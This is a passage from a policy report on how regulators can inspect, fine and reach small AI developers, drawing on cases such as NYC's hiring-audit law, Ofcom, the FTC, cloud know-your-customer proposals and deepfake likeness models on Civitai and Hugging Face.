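In the United States, a register may also be challenged under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to forbid it. Courts usually allow a state to require plain factual disclosures from businesses. They are stricter when the state requires opinions or more information than it needs. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities give the state a confidential list of their major donors, partly because officials hardly ever used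 the lists to start investigations. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech. A rule requiring AI developers to register their addresses is therefore much more likely to survive a challenge than one requiring them to give their views on catastrophic risk.

A licence to publish weights would face a stronger challenge, since courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before someone speaks. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. Since 1965 the Supreme Court has required film licensing schemes to decide quickly, allow prompt court review and put the burden of proof on the censor. An office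 reviewing thousands of models would struggle to meet those conditions.

Hobbyists who give models away have the best constitutional arguments against registration, because they are not selling anything and American law also protects anonymous speech. A register limited to services that charge customers or carry advertising would avoid most of these problems. It would leave out developers of free models, whom regulators could hardly find anyway, and still cover most of the apps that make money from those models.

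## Inspecting and penalising thousands of developers

A register gives officials developers' names and addresses, but someone still has to check whether those developers obey the law. An authority can examine a few dozen large companies every year but only a fraction of several thousand small ones, so it has to rely on the rest obeying because they fear being examined next.

### How large a fine has to be

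Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, put the idea in a simple form. A developer that cares only about money breaks a rule if:

g > p × f

Here g is what the developer gains by breaking the rule, p is the chance that the authority catches it, and f is the fine.

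Suppose 20 inspectors each review 25 firms a year. Their 500 reviews cover 10% of 5,000 firms. If every review of a guilty firm uncovers the violation, such a firm has a 10% chance of being caught, and a fine deters it only if the fine exceeds ten times the gain. A developer that saves $30,000 by skipping safety tests must therefore face a fine of more than $300,000. If the law caps the fine at $100,000, the authority would need more than 60 inspectors to deter that developer.

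Legal caps on fines are often far too low by this measure. Under the EU AI Act, a small firm with turnover of €2 million can be fined at most €60,000 for most breaches. With a 10% chance of being caught, the expected fine is at most €6,000, so a firm that thinks only about money would ignore any duty that costs more than that.

A government could employ fewer inspectors if it raised fines. A 10% chance of a $300,000 fine and a 1% chance of a $3 million fine both cost an offender $30,000 on average, but the second needs a tenth as many reviews. Polinsky and Shavell show that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to inspect rarely and fine offenders everything they own. They add that most people dislike risk, which is a reason to prefer smaller fines and more inspections.

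Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly believe the probability of conviction affects crime more than the severity of punishment does. This seems likely to hold for small developers, many of whom will never read the penalty clause of an AI law but might hear that an inspector has contacted someone they know.

### Developers who cannot pay

No fine can take more than the offender has. If w is the developer's wealth, the condition for breaking the rule becomes:

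g > p × (f or w, whichever is smaller)

A firm with $500,000 in assets might gain $2 million by breaking a rule. If its owners pay the $2 million out to themselves as it comes in, the most the firm can then lose is $500,000. The owners come out $1.5 million ahead even if the authority is certain to catch the firm and fines it a billion dollars. If the chance of being caught is 10%, the expected loss is at most $50,000, so any gain above that is worth the risk. This depends on the owners taking the money out first, since an authority that acts while the $2 million is still in the firm's account can take that too.

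Lawyers call someone who can't pay a judgment in full "judgment-proof". In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) explains that a person with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. Such people take too little care to prevent accidents, and they take up risky activities that they would avoid if they had to pay for all the damage. Large companies can be judgment-proof too if the possible harm is big enough. One of Shavell's examples is an electricity company with assets of $100 million whose nuclear plant could cause billions of dollars of damage. A small app maker becomes judgment-proof at a much lower level of harm.

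Acting quickly can help when raising the fine would not. If an abusive app earns $40,000 a month, closing it after two months instead of twelve cuts the owner's gain from $480,000 to $80,000. Owners then have much less reason to run such an app, and it has fewer victims.

### Liability, insurance and personal penalties

Lawsuits by victims cost a regulator nothing. Polinsky and Shavell argue that private suits work well when the victim knows who caused the harm, as with a broken contract, and that public enforcement is often better when someone has to find out who caused it. A person who loses money to a scammer using a cloned voice will rarely know which app made the clone. Lawsuits also share a weakness with fines, because the developer may be unable to pay.

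Whether a developer takes care can depend on the type of liability. Under strict liability a developer pays for any harm it causes, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Suppose a developer with $500,000 could spend $22,000 on testing that would cut the yearly chance of a $2 million accident from 5% to 1%. The testing would prevent $80,000 of expected harm, far more than it costs. Under strict liability it would save the developer only 4% of $500,000, or $20,000, so the developer would skip it. Under negligence a careful developer owes nothing, so testing would save 5% of $500,000, or $25,000, and the developer would do it. Shavell found more generally that negligence keeps some judgment-proof people careful when strict liability would not.

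Europe is moving towards strict liability for software. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone injured by a defective product does not have to prove that the maker was careless. The directive does not cover free, open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity. If the maker is outside the EU, the victim can claim from the importer or the maker's representative in the EU. Shavell argues that extending liability to another party in this way reduces risk to the degree that the other party has money to lose and can control what the maker does.

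Compulsory insurance would make sure victims get paid. Few judgment-proof developers would buy insurance voluntarily, because part of the premium would cover losses they could never pay anyway. For the firm above, that share would be three-quarters for $2 million of cover.

The effect of compulsory insurance on a developer's conduct depends on whether the insurer can verify the developer's testing. If it can, a fair premium falls from $100,000 a year to $20,000, and the developer will spend $22,000 to get the discount. If the insurer can't tell careful developers from careless ones, it charges them all the same premium, and a fully insured developer has no reason to test. Shavell (2005) confirms both effects in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* and warns that such requirements can also keep people with few assets out of an activity.

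An AI insurer could probably check whether a developer had run a standard test or installed a filter, but would find it much harder to judge how carefully the developer chose its training data. Insurers also have few past claims to base prices on. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, has offered them wording that excludes harm from generative AI. Even a fair premium of $20,000 would shut down an app that earns $50 a month. Insurance also normally excludes deliberate wrongdoing, so it would do nothing about tools built for abuse.

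A government could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of money. Shavell thinks this is too blunt. For example, a chemical plant might be able to cause several million dollars of damage but cause only $100,000 on average. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would exclude people who could easily pay for the average damage.

Regulators can deal with owners who empty a company to avoid a fine by making directors personally liable. Britain did this for nuisance calls in December 2018, after firms had repeatedly gone into liquidation to avoid fines. The Information Commissioner can now fine a director up to £500,000, even if the company no longer exists. The same approach would suit a small AI company whose owner keeps closing one app and opening another. It would not help with a hobbyist who has no company, and so is already personally liable, or with a director whom nobody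 can identify.

Prison can deter people who have no money to pay a fine, but it is expensive for the state. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that courts should use it only when a fine equal to the offender's entire wealth would still be too small to deter the offence. By that standard, prison is much more appropriate for someone who knowingly sells a tool for a serious crime than for someone whose start-up filed its documents late.

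### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. An employer that uses certain automated tools to screen job applicants must pay an independent auditor to test the tool each year for bias by sex and race. The employer must also publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Two groups of investigators have since measured how the law works.

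The duties fall on the employer, although most employers rent the software from a developer. The city can regulate employers within its borders but not software firms elsewhere.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) looked for the audits and notices. They drew a random sample of 391 employers, mostly from firms that had recently hired Cornell University graduates. In October and November 2023, 155 students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching for its documents as a job applicant might. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers in case the search had missed something.

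They found 18 audit reports (5% of employers) and 13 notices (3%). Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, the figures were 14 and 12. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had published both documents.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might send its notices by email, or might have decided that the law did not apply to its tool. City rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other judgments. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said it didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can count the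 employers that comply but can't tell how many were required to.

The published audits may also be unrepresentative. They contained 386 impact ratios, each of which divides the rate at which a tool favours one group by the rate for the most successful group. Only nine were below 0.8, the level below which American officials begin to suspect discrimination. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, score below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. A single year-long violation could cost an employer at most $547,500, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. An employer with a bad audit might therefore rationally hide it, especially if it doesn't expect to be inspected.

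In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement up to June 2025. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the auditors interviewed officials, read the city's procedures, made test calls to its complaints line and repeated the city's review of 32 companies that had published bias audits.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of test calls to the complaints line never reached the department responsible. One caller was told to complain to the employer. When city officials reviewed the 32 companies, they found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential ones. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

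If all 17 problems were real, the officials noticed about 6% of them. At that rate, the chance that the authority with 20 inspectors catches a guilty firm falls from 10% to about 0.6%, and the fine would have to be 170 times the gain. Training the inspectors properly would raise that chance far more than doubling their number.

The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The first point is weak because the city lost three-quarters of the test complaints, so it can't conclude much from receiving few real ones. The city agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to study why it got so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully the potential violations the auditors had found.

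Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's auditors later concluded that it had this power and rarely used it. Either way, the city had no list of employers that use these tools. A register that included employers claiming an exemption, like the EU's database of high-risk systems, would have given inspectors a starting point.

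### Choosing whom to inspect

Complaints are the cheapest way to find violations, but they depend on victims noticing the harm and knowing where to report it. A rejected job applicant rarely knows that software scored the application. Complaints work better for a companion chatbot that sends a child sexual messages, because a parent can see the messages and name the app.

In a sweep, an authority checks many firms for one problem in a short time. In early 2024, 26 privacy authorities spent a week examining about 1,000 websites and apps for designs that push people into giving up their data, and found at least one such design in 97% of them. A sweep gives a good estimate of how common a problem is, but it can't examine each firm closely. An authority that finds nearly every firm at fault also still has to decide which ones to pursue.

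Software can extend a sweep to far more firms. In 2021 the Austrian privacy group noyb used a scanner to find unlawful cookie banners and sent draft complaints to more than 500 companies. Within a month they had fixed 42% of the violations, although 82% of the companies had not fixed everything. A similar scanner could check whether an AI app displays a registration number, an age check or a label on its pictures. It could also send a chatbot a fixed set of dangerous requests. It couldn't detect how a developer had trained the model, and a dishonest developer could program the app to recognise the test.

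Risk ranking lets an authority concentrate on the firms most likely to do serious harm. Suppose the 20 inspectors review the 400 riskiest firms every year and use their other 100 reviews for random checks on the remaining 4,600. A fine only slightly larger than the gain is enough to deter the risky firms. The others have about a 2% chance of being reviewed, so their fine would have to be 46 times the gain. This weaker deterrence is worth accepting if the ranking is accurate, which the random checks are meant to test.

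### Ofcom and small but risky services

Ofcom regulates more than 100,000 services under the Online Safety Act and ranks them by risk. According to SCL's *Ofcom sets out online safety priorities and roadmap*, Ofcom considers the number of users, the severity of the possible harm, the vulnerability of the people affected, whether problems are widespread and recurring, and how the provider responds to risks that come to light. A very small forum can score highly on every factor except the number of users.

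Most cases start without a formal investigation. GRC Report's *Ofcom Sets Out Enforcement Approach as UK Online Safety Regime Takes Hold* describes steps that include guidance, warning letters, meetings, legally binding requests for information, and reports by independent experts. For instance, Ofcom concluded that Snapchat's assessment of illegal content understated the risks, and gave its owner a last chance to correct it before opening an investigation. Letters cost little, so Ofcom can contact many more firms than it could investigate.

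Ofcom has had a taskforce for small but risky services since 2024. Its *UK children protected from more high-risk sites* (2026) reports the taskforce's results with sites that host content harmful to children. Two sites showing graphic violence introduced age checks. Seven others, five showing graphic violence and two hosting suicide content, blocked visitors from the UK. Ofcom accepts such blocks as protection for UK users. The blocks don't protect users elsewhere, and people in the UK can get around them with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes their connection appear to come from another country.

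Nine sites is a small result for a taskforce, but each could do a lot of damage, and Ofcom got these changes without a court case. The figures exclude sites that ignored the taskforce, so they can't show its success rate.

Formal cases grew quickly. By October 2025, Ofcom (2025) had opened 21 investigations into the providers of 69 sites and apps. By August 2026 it had investigated more than 100 platforms, only about one in a thousand of the services it regulates. Some investigations ended because the provider was leaving the British market, according to Ofcom's *Online Safety Industry Bulletin March 2026* (2026). The same bulletin announced a £1.35 million fine for 8579 LLC, which had not put effective age checks on its adult services.

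Ofcom has collected little of the money it is owed in fines. Griffiths (2026) reported in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee dated 6 October 2026, that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth over £7 million in total. Two providers had paid a combined £135,000, less than 2% of the total. Ofcom has begun to pursue the other debts, so the share may rise. If it stayed at 2%, even an authority that caught every offender would have to set fines at 50 times the offender's gain to deter offences.

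### The FTC and China's campaigns

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has no special law on AI. It uses its general power against unfair and deceptive business practices, which applies to firms of almost any size. In September 2024 it announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. The targets, as the FTC described them, included a tool for writing fake reviews, a service that sold itself as an "AI lawyer", and companies that promised people an income from AI-run online shops.

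The FTC had filed 13 cases over false claims about AI by 21 May 2026, according to DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026). Seven of the last eight concerned claims that firms had made to other businesses. In the most recent of these cases, the FTC alleged that three marketing companies had deceived customers about an AI service called "Active Listening". In August it finalised orders requiring the companies to pay a total of $930,000 to settle the allegations (FTC, 2026). Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, finds that scrutiny of misleading AI claims has, if anything, intensified.

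Thirteen cases in more than two years is very few for a country with thousands of AI firms. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It can order the company to stop, and the company then risks a fine of more than $50,000 for each breach of the order.

Most of these cases concern products that did less than the seller promised. A developer who truthfully advertises a harmful tool hasn't deceived anyone, so the FTC would have to show that the tool is unfair, which is harder. Policy has also moved against such cases. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the government told the FTC to review past orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation" (quoted in Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*). That December the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, the maker of the tool for fake reviews.

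China works on a much larger scale. In April 2025 the CAC, the country's internet regulator, began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI. Its targets included services that had skipped the required filing. In June the CAC announced that the first phase had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, removed about 960,000 pieces of content and penalised about 3,700 accounts. In February 2026 it reported action against more than 13,000 accounts and the removal of over 540,000 posts for AI-generated material without the required label.

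The CAC can act on this scale because it orders app stores and social media companies to carry out most of the removals. Its figures don't show how many products came back under another name, and they don't separate dangerous products from ones that only lacked a filing or broke censorship rules. A democracy could also order intermediaries to remove products, but it would have to give reasons for each removal and let developers appeal, which takes time.

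### Europe's enforcement capacity

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models in the EU. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models and fine their providers. National authorities supervise most other AI products, including nearly everything that small app makers sell.

In 2025 the Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff, but they also work on research funding, policy and support for companies. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer compared early budgets in *Global AI Governance* and found that the AI Office had €46.5 million, while Britain's AI Safety Institute, which tests models but can't fine anyone, had €116 million. The AI Office's team may be large enough to oversee the few dozen companies that make the most capable models. It could not examine tens of thousands of modified models, though hardly any of those count as new models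 under the EU's one-third rule.

National authorities are less ready. Each government had to name its authorities by 2 August 2025, and many missed the deadline. The Act requires governments to give them adequate staff and money but sets no minimum. The authorities have more time to prepare than the Act originally gave them, because the rules for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring now start in December 2027. But the Act's bans, such as the one on AI that manipulates people into harming themselves, already apply to firms of every size, and an authority without inspectors can't enforce them.

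EU privacy law is a discouraging precedent. Hacker and colleagues say it long fell short of its promise because authorities under-enforced it against big technology companies. They expect less trouble with small AI firms, which have less power to resist and compete less with regulators for expert staff. That is plausible for any single case, but regulators would still have thousands of developers to oversee.

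### Developers abroad

Ofcom's fines go unpaid mainly because they are hard to enforce abroad, and Griffiths says the vast majority of the small, risky services in its early cases are based overseas. If a company has property in Britain, Ofcom can get a court judgment and send bailiffs. Otherwise, Ofcom has to find the owners and their assets in another country, and a court there has to recognise the British judgment. Some providers deliberately register in places where companies have to reveal little about their owners.

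American courts generally refuse to collect fines for foreign governments. The online forum 4chan sued Ofcom in a US federal court in August 2025, and Ofcom announced a £20,000 fine against it that October. Ofcom has said it will keep pursuing companies outside the UK, despite what Slaughter and May's *UK and EU ramp up online safety enforcement* calls "legal and political headwinds".

#### Local representatives

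The EU AI Act requires foreign providers of high-risk systems and most general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU. The representative keeps the technical documents and answers the authorities' questions, but the authorities may not be able to fine it for the provider's breaches. In 2021, an English court held that a representative appointed under the similar rule in privacy law was not liable for the foreign company's breaches.

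An uncooperative company can refuse to appoint one. Clearview AI, a small American firm, built a facial recognition tool from billions of photographs it had collected online. Between 2022 and 2024, the privacy authorities of Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it a total of €90.5 million. Clearview replied that it had no business in the EU, and it has reportedly paid nothing. The Dutch authority then said it was looking into whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible, which might discourage them from travelling to Europe.

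#### Blocking

If a service keeps breaking the law, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment and advertising firms to withdraw their services from it, or internet providers to block access to it, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into the provider of two image board services*. Ofcom can also fine the provider up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But if a foreign provider never intends to pay, losing its British income may hurt it far more than the fine.

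Griffiths's letter describes several weaknesses in this power. Ofcom can seek an order only while the breach continues, so a site can block British visitors until the case ends and then let them back in. An unpaid fine is not enough on its own to justify an order. Even a temporary order needs nearly as much evidence as a full one. The site can also reappear at a new address, and the law doesn't clearly let a court make its order cover copies automatically. Griffiths suggests changing all of these rules and letting Ofcom impose urgent temporary measures without going to court.

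The proposal on unpaid fines is the most useful for regulating small developers abroad. At present a provider can ignore a fine, start to comply, and face no further consequence in Britain. If it could lose its British customers for not paying, it would have a reason to pay as long as the fine was smaller than the income it expected from them.

Blocking can stop most people in a country from reaching a website that runs a harmful model, but it works only on services and can't affect a copy of the model that someone has already downloaded.

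#### Cooperation between authorities

Authorities in different countries can investigate a developer together. Britain and Australia did this with Clearview, then each decided the case under its own law. Sharing evidence saves time and helps small countries with few technical experts. But collecting a fine still requires help from the developer's home country, which may have no equivalent law or may regard the foreign one as an attack on free speech or on its industry.

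Hacker and colleagues are more optimistic about what countries can do alone. They distinguish the few countries where companies develop the leading models, mainly the United States and China, from "deployer states", where businesses adapt and use them. They argue that adapting a model is much like ordinary software development, so the firms that do it will be numerous and often local. A government can penalise a local firm without foreign help. Firms that obey the law also have an interest in reporting rivals that don't, and in demanding safer models from their suppliers.

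This argument is convincing for AI that businesses use. If a Danish hospital buys a diagnostic tool from a two-person company in Texas, Denmark can regulate the hospital, and the company has to meet Danish requirements to keep its customer. New York City used the same approach when it put the duties on employers. The argument fails for an app that a developer abroad sells directly to consumers, because there is no local business to regulate. Most of Ofcom's early cases were of this kind.

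Hacker and colleagues concede that only a handful of governments can enforce their rules on foreign developers of the underlying models. They suggest that other countries work together in international standards bodies, where each national member usually has one vote. Under the EU AI Act, a company that follows certain recognised technical standards is presumed to comply with the matching legal duties, so a country can influence foreign developers by helping to write those standards. Published standards would help honest small firms, which could follow them instead of paying a lawyer to interpret the law, but would do nothing about developers who avoid being found.

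## Duties on cloud providers, model suppliers and sharing sites

Almost every small developer, including one that hides from regulators, rents computers, builds on someone else's model or publishes on someone else's site. A handful of companies supply most of these services, and they have known addresses and enough money to pay fines. A government that puts duties on these companies can affect thousands of developers without having to find each one.

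### When gatekeeper duties work

Legal scholars call a firm in this position a gatekeeper. It can prevent others' misconduct by refusing to help, as an accountant can by declining to approve a fraudulent client's books. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold such a firm liable for what others do. Liability makes sense only if ordinary penalties fail to deter the wrongdoers and the gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to stop them. Fines often fail to deter small developers who have no money or live abroad.

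Three practical conditions also have to hold:

- The gatekeeper can detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.
- It can stop the misconduct at an acceptable cost, including the cost of turning away honest customers.
- The wrongdoer cannot easily switch to a laxer gatekeeper.

The hardest problem is usually that app owners can switch providers. If nine hosting companies turn away an abusive app and a tenth accepts it, the owner loses only the time it takes to move. The owner of an app that earns $40,000 a month can pay the tenth company several times the normal price.

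### Cloud providers

Cloud providers rent out computers, including the chips on which developers train models. A know-your-customer check would make them verify who each customer is and keep or report that information, as banks already do to combat money laundering. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed such a scheme for the United States. It would work like this:

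1. The government sets a threshold for total compute, at first roughly the amount that went into GPT-4, and reviews it regularly.
2. The provider adds up each customer's chip-hours, which it already records for billing, and converts them into operations. It takes note when a customer reaches, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold.
3. Before crossing the threshold, the customer must name its directors and everyone who controls it or owns at least 25% of it. The provider checks the answers against official registers and asks what the computing is for.
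4. The provider reports customers who fit a high-risk profile, for example because they are on a sanctions list or won't explain where their money comes from.
5. It refuses or cuts off service where the rules require it, and keeps a record of each decision.

The second step converts chip-hours into operations. An H100 chip at top speed does about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour. A common estimate for training GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take 5.6 million chip-hours at top speed, or about 14 million at a more realistic 40% of that speed. The provider can count the hours without looking at the customer's data or code.

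At this scale, Kraakman's first two conditions are fairly easy to meet. A customer who wants thousands of linked chips usually has to negotiate with a sales team, so the provider knows about the order in advance. Egan and Heim expect most customers to be either far below the threshold or far above it, which would leave few borderline cases.

A customer could still split a large job among several cloud providers. Banks have the same problem with people who break up cash deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold. Providers could catch this by comparing records, but competition law may restrict what rivals can share. Providers also find it hard to tell whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) treats making that distinction as a separate technical task from verifying identities and counting compute.

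Providers may ignore such a duty until someone enforces it, as most American banks once did. Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce the banks' reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Compliance later became expensive, costing American financial institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. The cloud scheme would cost far less because it would cover only a few very large customers.

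#### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

In January 2024 the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule with two duties for American cloud providers. Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers* explains that the first would have required providers and their foreign resellers to verify their foreign customers' identities ("IaaS" means renting out computing infrastructure). This duty had no compute threshold, so it would have covered even a student abroad who rented one chip. Providers would have collected basic details such as the customer's name, address, source of payment and internet addresses.

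The second duty was to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* notes that a provider would have had to report if it knew of such a training run or knew that one was highly likely, so it could not have avoided the duty by deliberately not asking. The provisional threshold was 10²⁶ FLOP, the same as in Biden's 2023 executive order.

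The rule seems to have stalled. The requirement to report training lost its legal basis when Trump revoked that order. The identity checks could have gone ahead, because they rested on an order Trump signed in January 2021. But AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), which relies on a copy from March 2025, lists the whole rule as proposed but not enacted, and no final version appears to have followed.

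#### Why small jobs escape notice

Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes about 40 million times less compute than the estimate for training GPT-4. The job looks the same in a cloud provider's billing records whether the customer is training the model to summarise recipes or to stop refusing dangerous requests.

Egan and Heim considered a threshold low enough to cover all AI models but rejected it because it would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful. They accept that some smaller models are dangerous and would leave those to other safeguards. Even with a very low threshold, the provider would get the customer's name without finding out what the model had learned.

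Some developers do not need a cloud provider. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found, from published guides and model descriptions, that people can adapt an image model on a home computer to reproduce a particular person's face.

Basic identity records could still help investigators trace small developers after a harm has occurred. If a victim reports an app, investigators could ask the host who paid for the server. Egan and Heim suggest a tiered system, with light checks on every customer and thorough checks on those above the threshold. Honest hosts would then have better evidence to provide, though an offender could use false papers or a foreign host.

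### Companies that sell access to models

An app maker that builds on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google usually sends each user's request to that company's servers. To get access, the app maker must accept terms of use that forbid uses such as fraud, sexual deepfakes and sexual content involving children. Even if it has never signed a safety pledge, it is therefore bound by contract to some of the same rules, and the supplier can stop the app from working within minutes by cancelling its access.

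In November 2025, for example, the American consumer group PIRG found that Kumma, an AI teddy bear from the small Singapore company FoloToy, would discuss sexual topics with children and tell them where to find knives. The toy ran on an OpenAI model. OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days, much faster than a regulator could have completed a case, and FoloToy temporarily stopped selling its toys. But OpenAI acted only after outsiders had tested the toy and published the results.

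Suppliers are well placed to detect misuse because they can scan both requests and answers. They can see less when a business customer has an agreement that bars them from storing its data. Criminals can also use someone else's account. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that allegedly used stolen customer credentials to bypass the safeguards on its image service and sold that access to others.

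Published enforcement figures give little information about app makers. OpenAI sent 75,027 reports to the American clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2025, up from 947 a year earlier. More users, new ways to upload pictures and better detection could have contributed to the rise. Suppliers also describe individual networks of scammers and propagandists that they have banned, but they don't usually report how many businesses they cut off or how much misuse they miss.

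#### Where open weights begin

A supplier cannot cut off a developer that has downloaded an open-weight model and runs it on its own machine. An app maker that OpenAI bans can switch to an open-weight model. These models are a few months behind proprietary ones, but that lag would not hold back an undressing tool.

The licence for an open-weight model can still influence companies that operate openly. In July 2025 Stability AI, the maker of Stable Diffusion, banned using its models to make sexually explicit content. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) said the site would comply by removing Stability AI's core models from Civitai's image generator. Anyone who had already downloaded one of those models could ignore the new terms, and Stability AI would be unlikely to find out.

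Many small developers pay a hosting company to run open models for them, and the host can monitor requests much as OpenAI does. In 2023 Civitai's image generator ran through a company called OctoML, which in turn used Amazon's servers. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reports that OctoML executives had said some of the images "could be categorized as child pornography". The two companies added filters after 404 Media investigated, but Civitai said it had found a possible new supplier. OctoML could detect and stop the misuse, but Kraakman's third condition was not met because Civitai could replace OctoML.

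### Sharing sites

Hugging Face hosts models of all kinds, while Civitai concentrates on images. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) quotes users who found it much easier to make pictures with Civitai, partly because the site shows what each model can produce. Outside developers make most of the models on both sites. Either site could remove a harmful model or ban its developer, even if that developer is small or anonymous.

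Hugging Face and Civitai both had rules against sexual deepfakes by early 2025. Hugging Face prohibited sexual content created without the explicit consent of the people in it. Civitai prohibited showing real people in "any mature or suggestive context", but this applied only to pictures on its site, not to what a model could make elsewhere. Someone could therefore upload a model that generated images of an actress, with innocent sample pictures, without breaking Civitai's rules.

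#### The likeness-model study

Hawkins and colleagues, at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how many models on these sites were meant to reproduce real people. They first collected the records of all 34,439 models on Civitai that their authors had tagged "Celebrity". These models were uploaded between November 2022 and December 2024 and had 14.9 million downloads in total. Some depicted little-known people, including an Instagram user with fewer than 10,000 followers.

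They then excluded rarely used models and read the names and descriptions of 15,349 models based on Stable Diffusion or Flux, a newer family of open image models.

| | Hugging Face | Civitai |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models examined | 5,158 | 10,191 |
| Meant to depict a real person | 197 (3.8%) | 1,884 (18.5%) |

About 96% of these likeness models depicted women. The researchers found no sign in the descriptions that anyone had consented.

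The study did not measure how many sexual images people made, and for ethical reasons the researchers never ran the models. In the larger Civitai collection, 14.5% of models were tagged "sexy" and only 0.2% were tagged "nude", but the site's rules gave uploaders a reason to avoid explicit tags. The count also depends on uploaders tagging their models correctly, and it excludes models that people keep to themselves or share privately.

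A few uploaders accounted for much of the collection. One had posted 975 models, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had posted only one each. A site could therefore make a large difference by banning its most active offenders, although they could return under new names.

Civitai also let users offer a reward for a model or picture they wanted. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, examined 4,847 of these requests from October 2023 to January 2025. They sorted the requests with a language model, checked possible deepfakes by hand, and found 323 that asked for a real person's likeness. Only 24 of those were among the requests with explicit sample pictures. That may be an undercount, because the language model would not process such pictures and classified those requests by title and description alone.

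#### Payment pressure on Civitai

Civitai changed its rules in 2025 when it risked losing the ability to take card payments. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that the site first stopped creators earning money from content showing real people and made that content harder to find. The change did not satisfy its payment company, and card payments were due to stop on 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

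That week Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person, whether sexual or not. In its notice, *Policy Update* (2025), it said this was required to continue talks with specialist payment partners. The company also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, so payment pressure was probably not the only cause. A rival site, Tensor.Art, announced similar restrictions, which it described as temporary (404 Media, *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*).

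The payment companies succeeded because Civitai needed them, even though most uploaders did not. The likeness models in the Oxford study had earned about $1,500 in tips in total, so money can't have been the main motive for making them.

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 likeness models after the ban, according to data from the Zurich researchers Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic. Users organised to save copies before the models were deleted. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face under uninformative names, about a tenth of the number deleted. Other copies surely exist elsewhere. The ban made likeness models much harder for casual users to find but could not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

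#### Moderation at Hugging Face

In July 2025, Hugging Face removed some, but not all, of the deepfake porn models that Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* had reported to it. A year later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found more, including tools aimed at members of Congress. Most of the uploaders from the first investigation still seemed to have accounts.

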